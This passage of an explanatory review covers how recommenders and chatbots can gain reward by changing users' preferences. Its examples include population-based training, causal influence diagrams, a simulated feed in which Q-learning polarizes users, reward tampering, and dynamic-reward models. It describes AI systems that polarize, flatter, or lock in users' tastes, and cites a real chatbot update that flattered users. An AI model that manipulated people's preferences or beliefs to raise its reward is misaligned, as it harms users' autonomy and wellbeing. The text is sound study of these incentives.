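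In the prisoner's dilemma with swapping, an agent that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever agent comes next to that copy of the environment. Population-based training compares agents with one another, so cooperating helps a rival and makes the cooperator less likely to survive selection. Swapping also breaks the link that misled Q-learning, between an agent's last action and the state it faces.

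Swapping brought failures close to the level seen without an outer loop in both unit tests, and none of the Q-learning runs ended with an agent that mostly cooperated. The main exception was population-based training with ten agents and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method assumes that what happens in one copy doesn't affect the others. That would be hard to arrange on a social network, where users see and share each other's posts.

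### The simulated news recommender

The unit tests are deliberately artificial, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step, one user visits, and users of more loyal types visit more often. The recommender predicts which article the user will click on and puts one at the top of the page. The user's type then becomes slightly more interested in that kind of article, and its loyalty changes in proportion to how interested it already was. The recommender can therefore change both who visits and what they like.

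The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 learners. In the trials with population-based training, the outer loop selected among the learners by accuracy every ten steps.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster and reached a higher level. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and those interests shifted more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

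Some of this change would happen with any recommender, because the simulation's rules make users respond to whatever is at the top. The evidence for a revealed incentive is the difference between the two training methods. But that difference could have another cause, since a recommender that learns sooner may change its users sooner as a side effect of its choices. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, users changed less with population-based training than with ordinary training, and above 60% they changed more. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive.

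This comparison is useful but inconclusive, because a more uniform audience can itself raise accuracy. Retraining with interests and loyalty held fixed would better separate the explanations. The result also depends on the setup. It held as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. In the main experiment, the rate for loyalty was ten times that for interests.

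Context swapping failed in this simulation. With population-based training, it had no noticeable effect on how fast or how far users changed, and without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the site diverge, so a recommender that suits one audience no longer suits the next. The prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, has the same rules in every copy. Real audiences also differ from one another, so this failure is probably a better guide to deployed recommenders than the successes are. Other researchers later reran the simulation with a training objective designed to give no credit for changing users.

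### Outer loops in practice

Any procedure that tries several versions of a system and keeps the one with the best results acts as an outer loop, just as population-based training does. Companies do this when they run A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions and compare the outcomes. They also do it when they choose among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and when they search for the hyperparameters that give the best engagement. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that this cycle of retraining and tuning could push even recommenders with short-term objectives toward long-term manipulation.

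*Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta uses A/B tests to tune its systems. An automated search proposes weights for the engagement predictions that determine a post's rank, an A/B test measures how each set of weights performs, and the search uses the results to propose better ones. Google, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Lyft also use this type of search, according to the paper. Companies often run tests for more than two weeks because effects change over time. In one Meta test, the version that did best on the first day was not the best a week later. The longer a test keeps users on one version, the more its results include that version's effects on them.

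Effects change over time for many reasons, such as novelty wearing off or a lasting change in what people like. A two-week test counts changes from all of these causes. The models that make the predictions can be completely myopic while the search over their weights has a two-week horizon.

Until recently, these tests could apply only limited pressure because they were slow. Feng and colleagues write that companies usually test 8 to 64 versions at once but have time for only two to four rounds. Their method runs a two-week test alongside a series of tests that last a few days, each with a new random sample of users. Bringing in new users for each test is a little like context swapping, since no version keeps the same audience for long. But the short tests are used to predict two-week results, so the search still favors whatever does best over two weeks.

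Language models are now speeding up the outer loop. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a system at YouTube in which AI agents propose changes to a recommender, write the code, train the new versions and test them on live users. Wang and colleagues set this up as two nested problems:

- Inner: for a configuration c, find the model parameters φ(c) with the lowest training loss.
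- Outer: find the configuration c for which the model with parameters φ(c) scores highest on the company's long-term metrics.

A configuration includes the reward that the recommender learns from, so the outer loop can change the inner objective. In one case, an agent added a signal for whether a user was actively engaging with the site. This raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for the part of the site being tested by 0.17%. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run between one and ten. People still supply the initial idea and review the final results.

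*RecHarness* (2026) lists three systems besides Google's in which language models improve recommenders in a closed loop, and *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes agents that raised engagement in production by searching over a recommender's weights. In the unit tests, more learners and more frequent selection made failures more common, and this kind of automation allows more of both. The comparison is loose, though, because the long-term metrics still take days or weeks to measure. Wang and colleagues say their metrics are meant to capture long-term user satisfaction, but they did not measure whether the winning versions changed users' preferences.

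An A/B test can also hide an incentive. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out that a new algorithm starts its test with the users whom the old algorithm attracted and kept. A short test gives the new algorithm little time to change that mix of users, so it may barely reward the algorithm for driving away people who are hard to predict.

Chatbot developers select among versions too. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small share of users and looks at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It released the April 2025 update because these users liked it, although some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. At Meta, Han and colleagues compared three versions of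 a chatbot on at least a million prompts each. The versions that attracted more heart reactions had a more positive and bubbly tone, and the increase was greatest in emotional conversations such as role-play and relationship support. In both cases, user feedback favored a more agreeable chatbot, but neither company reported testing whether the chatbot had changed what people liked.

Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, shows how a chatbot could win an A/B test by changing what its users do. In one example, 100 people ask each of two models for help with a routine email. Both models give usable answers 90% of the time, but the better model's answers are more often excellent, which encourages people to come back with something harder. Users of the weaker model mostly stick to routine requests:

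| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests that are routine | 80 | 10 |
| Second requests that are difficult | 10 | 80 |
| Success on second requests | 83% | 72% |
| Average over both rounds | 87% | 81% |

The better model is at least as good on both kinds of request, yet it loses the A/B test because its users make harder requests. A comparison on a fixed set of requests would avoid this problem. Li splits the result of an A/B test into the difference between the models on the same requests and a term for the change in requests. This closely matches Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's division into learning and steering. If a company repeatedly keeps the winner of such tests, it may end up with chatbots that discourage people from making hard requests.

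Li's result is theoretical, however, and nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether the outer loops of real companies favor versions that change their users. Companies clearly select on results that include such changes, but how much of the gain comes from them is unknown. With gains as small as 0.05%, even a weak effect on preferences could decide which version a company chooses.

At the end of an A/B test, a company could give both groups the same version and see whether they still respond differently. Because users were assigned to their groups at random, a lasting difference would mean that the versions had changed them. With records from many such tests, the company could check whether the winning versions tended to be the ones that changed people most.

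## Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

Krueger and colleagues found hidden incentives by training learners and observing their behavior. A designer may want to know before building a system whether it could gain by changing people. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to check this with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what. Analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do once training has optimized it for a reward.

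### A diagram with three nodes

The smallest useful diagram of a recommender has three nodes:

- the action A, which is the choice of items to show
- the user's preference state θ after seeing some of those items
- the reward R, which is the number of clicks

Three arrows connect them. A → θ is there because the items can change the user's taste, θ → R because taste affects clicks, and A → R because the choice of items affects clicks even if the user's taste stays the same.

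An arrow means that one variable may directly affect another. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct effect. An arrow into a decision instead means that the system knows the variable's value when it chooses. Arrows can't form a loop, so if a user's taste keeps changing, the diagram needs a separate θ for each step.

The diagram contains no numbers. To turn it into a full model, the designer gives each variable a rule that sets its value from the variables with arrows pointing to it, plus chance. The action gets its rule last, when training produces a policy.

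In the worked example, A can be the choice between 100 varied items and 100 sensational ones. Then θ is the user's taste after the first ten items, and R is the total number of clicks.

### What counts as an incentive

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment in which the user sees the items chosen by the best policy but has the taste they would have had after a different choice of items. There is an instrumental control incentive on θ if this swap changes the expected number of clicks. If several policies tie for best, the swap must change it for all of them. The swap isolates the part of the action's effect that reaches the reward through θ.

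The table shows this test applied to three users from the worked example and its variants. All three click on half of the varied items, regardless of what they saw before.

| Click rate on sensational items, before and after the first ten | Best policy | Clicks | Clicks after the swap | Incentive on θ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, then 80% | Sensational | 75 | 30 | Yes |
| 60%, then 80% | Sensational | 78 | 60 | Yes |
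| 30%, then 40% | Varied | 50 | 50 | No |

The definition is broad. In the middle row, the change in this user's taste meets it by adding 18 clicks, even though the change does not affect which policy is chosen. Everitt and colleagues mention an earlier notion of "intention" that includes only the variables that determine what the best policy does. It would presumably exclude the middle row, but they do not think anyone has properly formalized it.

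The definition also covers incentives to leave people's preferences unchanged. Suppose sensational items spoiled the last user's taste for varied ones. The best policy would still be to show varied items, but the swap would now lower the number of clicks. The system would have an instrumental control incentive on θ, and it would act on it by protecting the user's existing taste.

Side effects, however, do not count as instrumental control incentives. If a publisher paid a fixed fee for every sensational item shown, the best policy would show only sensational items and would change many users' tastes. But the fee doesn't depend on taste, so there would be no instrumental control incentive on θ.

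### Reading the incentive off the arrows

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the action through that variable to the reward. In the three-node diagram, A → θ → R is such a path.

If no path runs from A to θ, a different action would have left θ the same, so the swap changes nothing. If no path runs from θ to R, the swap changes θ but not the reward. In both cases there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show that whenever a diagram contains a path from A through θ to R, some choice of numbers makes the swap change the reward.

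So a diagram "admits" an incentive if some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce it, even though the actual numbers may not. All three users in the table have the same diagram, but the system has an incentive to influence only two of them. For this reason, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams only to rule incentives out.

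The path has to start at the action because a system may be unable to affect something that would be useful to control. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned at once but may have no way to bring that about. They argue that an earlier criterion, which required only a path from the variable to the reward, overstated the incentives that shape a system's behaviour. Similarly, the opinions a user held before a recommender's first recommendation affect clicks, but no path leads from the action to those opinions.

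The criterion needs only the arrows, so a designer can apply it without knowing how strong the effects are, but it can't show whether an incentive is strong or negligible. The designer also has to get the arrows right, which is harder for the parts of a diagram that describe people than for the parts that describe the software.

The theorem covers a single decision, but a real recommender makes many. To apply it, designers either treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, as in the table, or fix how the system will act later and analyse one action at a time. *MONA* (2025) uses the second approach to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a myopic method. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the system a control incentive on every later state and reward, while the myopic method limits that incentive to the next state and the rewards attached to it. A shorter horizon therefore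 removes paths through later states, but it leaves A → θ → R in place if the user's preferences change before the immediate reward arrives.

### A diagram that misses the user

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies the criterion to the way researchers usually set up recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state S is a record of recent recommendations and clicks. The system recommends something based on this record, the user's response updates the record, and the reward comes from comparing the new record with the old one.

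If a designer draws only these variables, every path from an action to a reward passes only through the click record. The diagram then admits an incentive to influence the click record, which the designer wants, but it doesn't show any possible incentive to influence preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students, Alice and Bob, to show why the diagram needs a node for the user's hidden opinions. A platform has recommended the same three articles about student politics to both, and both have clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so the next click depends on something outside the record.

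That node is θ. It has an arrow to the next click record, and each recommendation has an arrow to the next θ, because what people read can change what interests them. The diagram now contains this path:

recommendation → later preferences → later click record → later reward

Under the criterion, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences. The incentive was already possible, but the simpler diagram left out the variable for those preferences. The incentive can exist even if the system doesn't observe θ, because the criterion doesn't require an arrow from θ to the recommendation.

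### Learnable and exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this problem user tampering. They first define tampering as "learnable" if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at some point. This requires that the system can affect those preferences and that doing so raises its expected reward. Despite its name, learnability doesn't guarantee that a particular training method will find the behaviour, so it is close to what Krueger and colleagues call a present incentive.

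A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition is nearly the same as the test of retraining with θ held fixed. By this definition too, a recommender that shows sensational items to the middle user in the table is not exploiting tampering.

However, the condition "in at least one state" is too easy to meet. Suppose a myopic recommender has trained on varied histories, and the user whose click rate on sensational items rises from 30% to 80% has already seen ten of them. The recommender will show another, since 80% is higher than 50%. In the world where tastes never change, it would show a varied item. Because the two policies differ in that state, the recommender counts as exploiting tampering, even though it would never have led the user there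 and is only responding to a taste that already exists. Comparing the policies only on choices made before θ has changed would avoid this problem. Repeating the training several times would also help, because two runs can differ in some rare state by chance.

### A simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulator in which tampering is possible, to see whether a standard learning method would exploit it. In each session, a recommender shows one user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The user's θ consists of three click probabilities, capped at 0.75. There are five types of user:

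| User | Left-wing articles | Centrist articles | Right-wing articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Opposing content polarizes users in this simulator. When a left-leaning user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that is greater than 1 on average. Left-wing articles likewise make right-leaning users more likely, on average, to click on right-wing articles, and no article changes centrist users.

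The recommender's inputs are the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number the user clicked, but not θ or the user's type. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click at the end of the session counts almost as much as one at the start. They chose basic Q-learning over the neural-network version common in recommender research because the basic form provably converges to the best policy. If tampering increased clicks, a long enough training run should therefore find it.

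The trained recommender treated left-leaning users in three overlapping phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed which way the user leaned.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on.

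It did the reverse with right-leaning users, and it gave centrists roughly what they already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the policy on four types of user that were absent from training, and the same three phases appeared.

The middle phase can increase total clicks. Suppose a recommender has already identified its user as the strong-left one. Thirty left-wing articles get 12 clicks if the user's taste stays the same. If the recommender opens with eight right-wing articles, those get only 0.8 clicks on average. But if each one raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles by just over 8%, the rate goes from 0.40 to the cap of 0.75. The other 22 articles, all left-wing, then get 16.5 clicks, for a total of 17.3.

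Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with two baselines. One always recommends at random. The other, modeled on a bandit algorithm, recommends at random for the first third of the session and then always picks the source with the best click rate so far. For the centrist, whose taste never changes, random recommendations get 8 clicks in expectation, the bandit gets at most about 10.7, and no policy can average more than 12.

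Across the simulation, the bandit earned about as much reward as the learned policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this especially worrying, because training kept producing the polarizing policy when a much less manipulative one would have done about as well. A more reassuring reading is that basic Q-learning in a small simulator can pick up a slight advantage that might disappear in the noise of a real platform. The bandit also causes some polarization, since about a third of its ten random recommendations to a left-leaning or right-leaning user come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward a recommender would lose by never polarizing anyone.

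Their definition of exploitation requires a different baseline, the same Q-learner trained with polarization switched off. They instead infer exploitation from the learned policy, and the inference is convincing. Right-wing articles are among the worst choices for getting the next click from a strong-left user, yet most of those the recommender shows such a user come after it has had time to identify the user. Centrists are the only users the recommender can't polarize, and it leaves them alone, so they serve as a partial control.

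The main limitation is that Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization into the simulator. They based it on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization, but they heavily simplified the effect. Simulated users never leave because opposing articles annoy them, and their opinions change only in response to the feed. The simulation is good evidence that a method with a long horizon will find a way to increase its reward by changing preferences if one exists, but it can't show that one exists for real users.

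### Tampering with the reward or with the world

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had studied a related problem called reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid pushes rocks and diamonds toward a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles switches the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. The best policy for an ordinary agent is to set both rewards to +1 and push everything into the goal area.

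If social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues would count that as reward tampering too. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, and classify user tampering as tampering with the environment's dynamics. A recommender's reward function is a fixed piece of code that gives one point per click, and influencing the user doesn't alter that code. It changes how the user, who is part of the recommender's environment, responds to recommendations.

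The classification matters because several remedies for reward tampering depend on it. One is to score all future outcomes with today's reward function, so that a system gains nothing by changing the function later. Applied literally to a recommender, this doesn't remove the incentive to change users' tastes. The reward function is one point per click before and after the change, so clicks that result from altered tastes still count in full.

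Other remedies have the system learn the intended reward function from data the user provides, or use the function that would have resulted if the system had followed a safe policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that these fail because they assume that the reward function's hidden parameters, θ, don't affect the next state of the world. In a recommender, θ affects the next click, and clicks make up the state. A designer could remove clicks from the state, but then the recommender couldn't learn which recommendations work. Learning the intended function also assumes that the system's actions can't change that function, but recommendations can change θ.

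They think it is more promising to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences, but they warn that such a model goes out of date when the user develops new interests independently.

### When the reward is a rating

The argument is persuasive for clicks, but a chatbot may get its reward from a person's rating, which a developer can describe in two ways. In the first, the rating is an event in the world, and a fixed piece of code converts a thumbs-up into one point. The user is then part of the environment, as Kasirzadeh and Evans maintain. In the second, the user is the reward function, taking in an answer and producing a score, and θ contains the function's parameters.

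Both descriptions contain the path A → θ → R and give the same chance of a thumbs-up after any sequence of answers. The same policies are therefore optimal under both, and no experiment on the chatbot could tell the descriptions apart. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept that reward tampering depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans come close to the same point in an appendix, where the reward depends on reactions such as reading time, and a hidden part of the user shapes those reactions. If a rating replaces reading time, that hidden part plays the same role as the parameters of a reward function.

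For ratings, then, whether θ is part of the reward function or part of the environment is largely a choice of description. Whether the remedies work depends on whether θ affects anything besides the rating. Suppose a paid annotator rates one answer to a question that someone else wrote, and then leaves. A change in the annotator's preference state affects the score and nothing else in the chatbot's world, so this case fits the assumption that the reward function has no other effects. But a regular user whose opinions change will also ask different questions the next day, so the assumption fails under either description.

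Ratings are also harder to protect than code. A developer can copy a click-counting function and run it on any imagined outcome, but can't ask a user's earlier self to rate this month's answers.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish changing a reward function from feeding it false information. A self-driving car does the latter if it uses a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived. Similarly, a chatbot could get a thumbs-up by changing what a user values in an answer or by convincing the user that a wrong answer is right. The three-node diagram shows both as the same path, because θ includes the user's values and beliefs. But giving users a way to check facts would help only with the false belief.

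*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids the dispute by treating both user preferences and reward functions as examples of "delicate state", meaning any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) put θ inside the reward function and use a broader definition of influence, based on how a person's preferences would have developed without the system.

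## Reward functions that the system can change

In the worked example, the feed of 100 sensational items gets 75 clicks if each click counts as it happens. The user would have clicked on 30 of those items with their original taste and 80 with their final taste. The varied feed gets 50 clicks by all three measures because it doesn't change the user's taste. The sensational feed is therefore much worse than the varied one when judged by the user's original taste, and much better when judged by their final taste or by clicks as they happen.

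Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this kind of disagreement. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her health worries because that satisfies her more than being encouraged to eat well. Alice would then eat badly, feel fine about it and approve of the assistant, though her earlier self might be horrified.

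### A decision process with several judges

The standard model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the system, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores each step.

A dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds Θ, the set of preference states that a person can be in, and makes two changes:

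- The transition rule covers θ as well. Given the current state, the current θ and the action, it gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ.
- A family of reward functions replaces the single one. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in preference state θ would give to the system taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′.

The subscript lets a person in one preference state score a step that happens while they are in another. People often make such judgments. For example, someone can object today to a future in which a machine manipulates them and they are happy about it. A single event can therefore have several scores, one from each self (the person in a particular preference state), and the DR-MDP does not specify which should count.

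Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever the best available method for learning rewards would produce if a researcher applied it to the person in state θ. They don't assume that a single "true" reward function lies behind these learned rewards. To find one, researchers would need either a correct model of every bias in human feedback or a way to make people fully informed, impartial and calm. Carroll and colleagues expect researchers to have neither. The learned rewards therefore reflect hunger, mood and mistaken beliefs as well as values.

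### Putting θ into the state

The state in an ordinary MDP can include anything, so a designer could include θ and use one reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either chooses which θ to use for evaluating outcomes without defending the choice, or leaves the choice open.

The most natural version scores each step by the person's θ at that step, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated political feed. This amounts to deciding that only the current self counts. But the person also has a next θ, after the action has taken effect, and nothing in the mathematics favors one over the other. A designer who leaves open how the reward depends on θ still has to decide which θ to use.

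Carroll and colleagues also prove that once a designer has chosen an objective for a DR-MDP, an ordinary MDP exists with the same optimal policies. Its state contains the full history of world states, preference states and actions. Its reward is zero until the end, when it equals the value the objective assigns to that history. An ordinary MDP can therefore express any choice of which self should judge, so switching to one doesn't help the designer make that choice.

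### Influence compared with doing nothing

A policy is optimal for a given θ if it earns the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. The worked example is ambiguous because the varied feed scores higher under the original taste (50 to 30) and the sensational feed scores higher under the changed taste (80 to 50).

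People's preferences also change without any help from an AI system, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing, though it is hard to say what that would mean for an app that has to show something. They then define three terms:

- The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of preference states (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on) under the inaction policy.
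- A policy *influences the reward* if it produces a different distribution.
- An objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if every policy that is optimal under it influences the reward. If even one optimal policy leaves the natural evolution as it was, there is no such incentive.

This sense of "incentive" is stricter than in Krueger and colleagues and later Carroll and colleagues (2023), because influence that raises the reward may still not be part of the best policy.

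The new definition also differs from the instrumental control incentive of Everitt, Carey and colleagues. The publisher's fixed fee for sensational items creates no instrumental control incentive on θ. But every optimal policy changes many tastes as a side effect, so the fee does create an incentive for reward influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition. They include side effects because they doubt that these are generally harmless. Conversely, keeping a taste exactly as it is counts as influence under the new definition only if the taste would have changed without the recommender.

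Neither definition separates good influence from bad. A math tutor who teaches anything changes θ, and an assistant that serves breakfast may too, since a person who has just eaten no longer wants breakfast. Carroll and colleagues think that being full should generally not count as a change of reward function, but in their model this depends on what the reward-learning method can separate out. An incentive for reward influence is therefore a reason to look more closely at a system, but showing that the influence is harmful requires a further argument.

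### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state, or leaves him there. The two Bobs score the system's actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
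| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he later comes to believe it, while the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he later stops believing it. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts out in his original state. The *real-time reward* objective scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob still has his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 because he has been converted. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100(H − 1), and never showing them scores 10H. Leaving Bob alone is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but converting him is better over three, by 100 to 30. The best policy is then to convert him at once and keep him that way.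 Carroll and colleagues also prove that the real-time objective leads to influence in a fairly broad class of DR-MDPs if the horizon is long enough.

The *initial reward* objective evaluates every step with the reward function Bob had at the start. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points at every step under that function, so the best policy is not to show them.

The *final reward* objective scores the whole interaction using the preferences Bob has after the last action. This favors manipulation even with a horizon of one step. If the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the converted Bob gives that action +100. If it does nothing, Bob keeps his original preferences and gives that +10. The original Bob would give being shown the theory −100, but the objective never counts that score because his preferences have changed by the time the interaction is evaluated.

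| Policy and objective | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never show, any of the three objectives | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Always show, real-time reward | −100 | 0 | 100 | 800 |
| Always show, initial reward | −100 | −200 | −300 | −1,000 |
| Always show, final reward | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |

*Heroin model*, an older thought experiment on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case. A person would moderately avoid heroin if left alone, but would desperately seek it once an AI had forced some on them. If the AI judged its choice by what the person wanted afterwards, forcing the heroin would have stronger support than holding back, because the craving would be stronger than the aversion.

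### Locking in the first self

The initial reward objective protects Bob only because he starts out in his original state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. Suppose he has a small chance of losing interest on his own at any step. When he does, he returns to his original preferences and wants the system to stop, but it still scores its actions by the preferences he had as a conspiracy theorist, so it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

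Asking Bob again from time to time may not solve the problem. If the system has kept him converted, he will probably ask for more of the same, and the new reward function will match the old one.

Lock-in can also stop someone from discovering a new preference. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who can put onions in pots or deliver plates of soup. Both tasks raise the team's score, and doing either one makes the player enjoy it more. Suppose the player so far enjoys only delivering plates. Putting an onion in a pot as they pass would help the team, but they would start to enjoy that task too and then deliver fewer plates. A robot that optimizes the initial reward therefore has an incentive to block their way to the onions.

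A robot that optimizes real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until the player gives up and switches to onions. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who enjoys onions has more to enjoy than one who enjoys plates.

### The reluctant poet

A system scored by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to move the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

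Ambitious Derek scores a life of poetry highly, so an assistant that maximizes the initial reward objective will push him into that life and keep him there. Living it turns him into someone who wants out and scores each further step at −10. The assistant gains nothing from this change, but it can't give ambitious Derek what he wants without causing it. The objective ignores the later Derek's scores, so Carroll and colleagues can make them arbitrarily low without changing what the assistant does.

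Final reward does no better here. With more than one step to go, the best policy encourages Derek to write until the last step and then stops, presumably so that Derek is ambitious when he looks back. Real-time reward did badly with Bob, but its best policy here is to leave Derek alone.

A second example, admittedly rather implausible, makes the mechanism easier to see. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. He scores his current one unit a day at −1 and would score two units at 0. An assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This raises the score from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one, because he still misses his target and now worries about it too.

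### Which objective does real training use?

Carroll and colleagues ask which of these objectives each common training method resembles, because no developer explicitly chooses one. Some of the matches are much closer than others.

The closest match is between real-time reward and recommenders that use reinforcement learning. A user responds to each item as it arrives, and training adds up the responses, so the user's θ at each moment determines the reward for that moment. But the reward is a click, and people click on things they don't think well of, so the total reflects what tempts users at each moment as much as what they would endorse at that moment. The match also applies only to the minority of recommenders that optimize for future responses.

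Optimizing initial reward resembles learning a reward model once and then training a system to maximize it. Suppose a developer learns a personal reward model for the user of a therapy chatbot, then trains the chatbot against it on long simulated conversations. If the user currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will learn to encourage them, even if the user would have come to question them later. The match is exact only if the reward model is learned from the same person the chatbot will talk to, at a single point in time, and answering the developer's questions does not change that person.

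Commercial reward models don't meet these conditions. For example, Han and colleagues trained theirs on heart reactions from many users. Carroll and colleagues compare a model like this to a single fixed judge who may not correspond to any state a real person could be in. A fixed judge still ignores a user who changes their mind, and the poet example works with any fixed judge who admires poetry. But this kind of reward model locks in an average of many people's views, which the user may never have held.

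The loosest match is between final reward and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators read whole answers before comparing them, so they judge in whatever state the answers have left them. If each word of an answer counts as one step, the annotator's θ after the last word determines the reward for every step. On this view, flattery, an authoritative tone and hidden information can all win approval by changing the annotator. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of preference change somewhat. The match also requires each annotator to return to the same starting state before every new answer.

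If a whole answer counts as one step instead, the same training is myopic, because only the rating of the next answer matters. Carroll and colleagues list RLHF under both headings. The label probably matters less than when the person gives the rating. With a single step, real-time and final reward differ only in whether the person judges before or after the action has affected them, and annotators judge after. So the one-step version of Bob's story is the most directly relevant to chatbots.

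Another gap is that the annotator and the user are often different people. Training on annotators' comparisons creates an incentive to influence annotators, and what influences them may not influence users. Thumbs-up ratings from users, which OpenAI included in its April 2025 update, close this gap because the person the chatbot influences also does the scoring. Training on one rating for a whole conversation would come even closer to final reward, and adding up a rating for every answer would resemble real-time reward.

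All of these matches depend on three simplifying assumptions: the system can work out a person's θ from what it observes, people with the same θ change in the same ways, and training covers a wide enough range of people. Where the assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes many selves in ways that are hard to analyze. Carroll and colleagues think that such systems would almost certainly still have incentives to influence people, since an arbitrary mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance between selves. This is plausible, but their argument is informal.

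### What invented examples can prove

A skeptic can fairly object that the example's numbers were chosen to produce its results. Suppose converted Bob scores conspiracy theories at +12 instead of +100. Under real-time reward, converting him then yields more total reward only over horizons of 57 steps or more. At +10, it never does, and under final reward the two policies tie, so the incentive disappears by definition. Yet converted Bob would want the same policy in all three cases. The result depends on how his enthusiasm compares with original Bob's contentment, and it isn't obvious that the two selves' scores share a scale.

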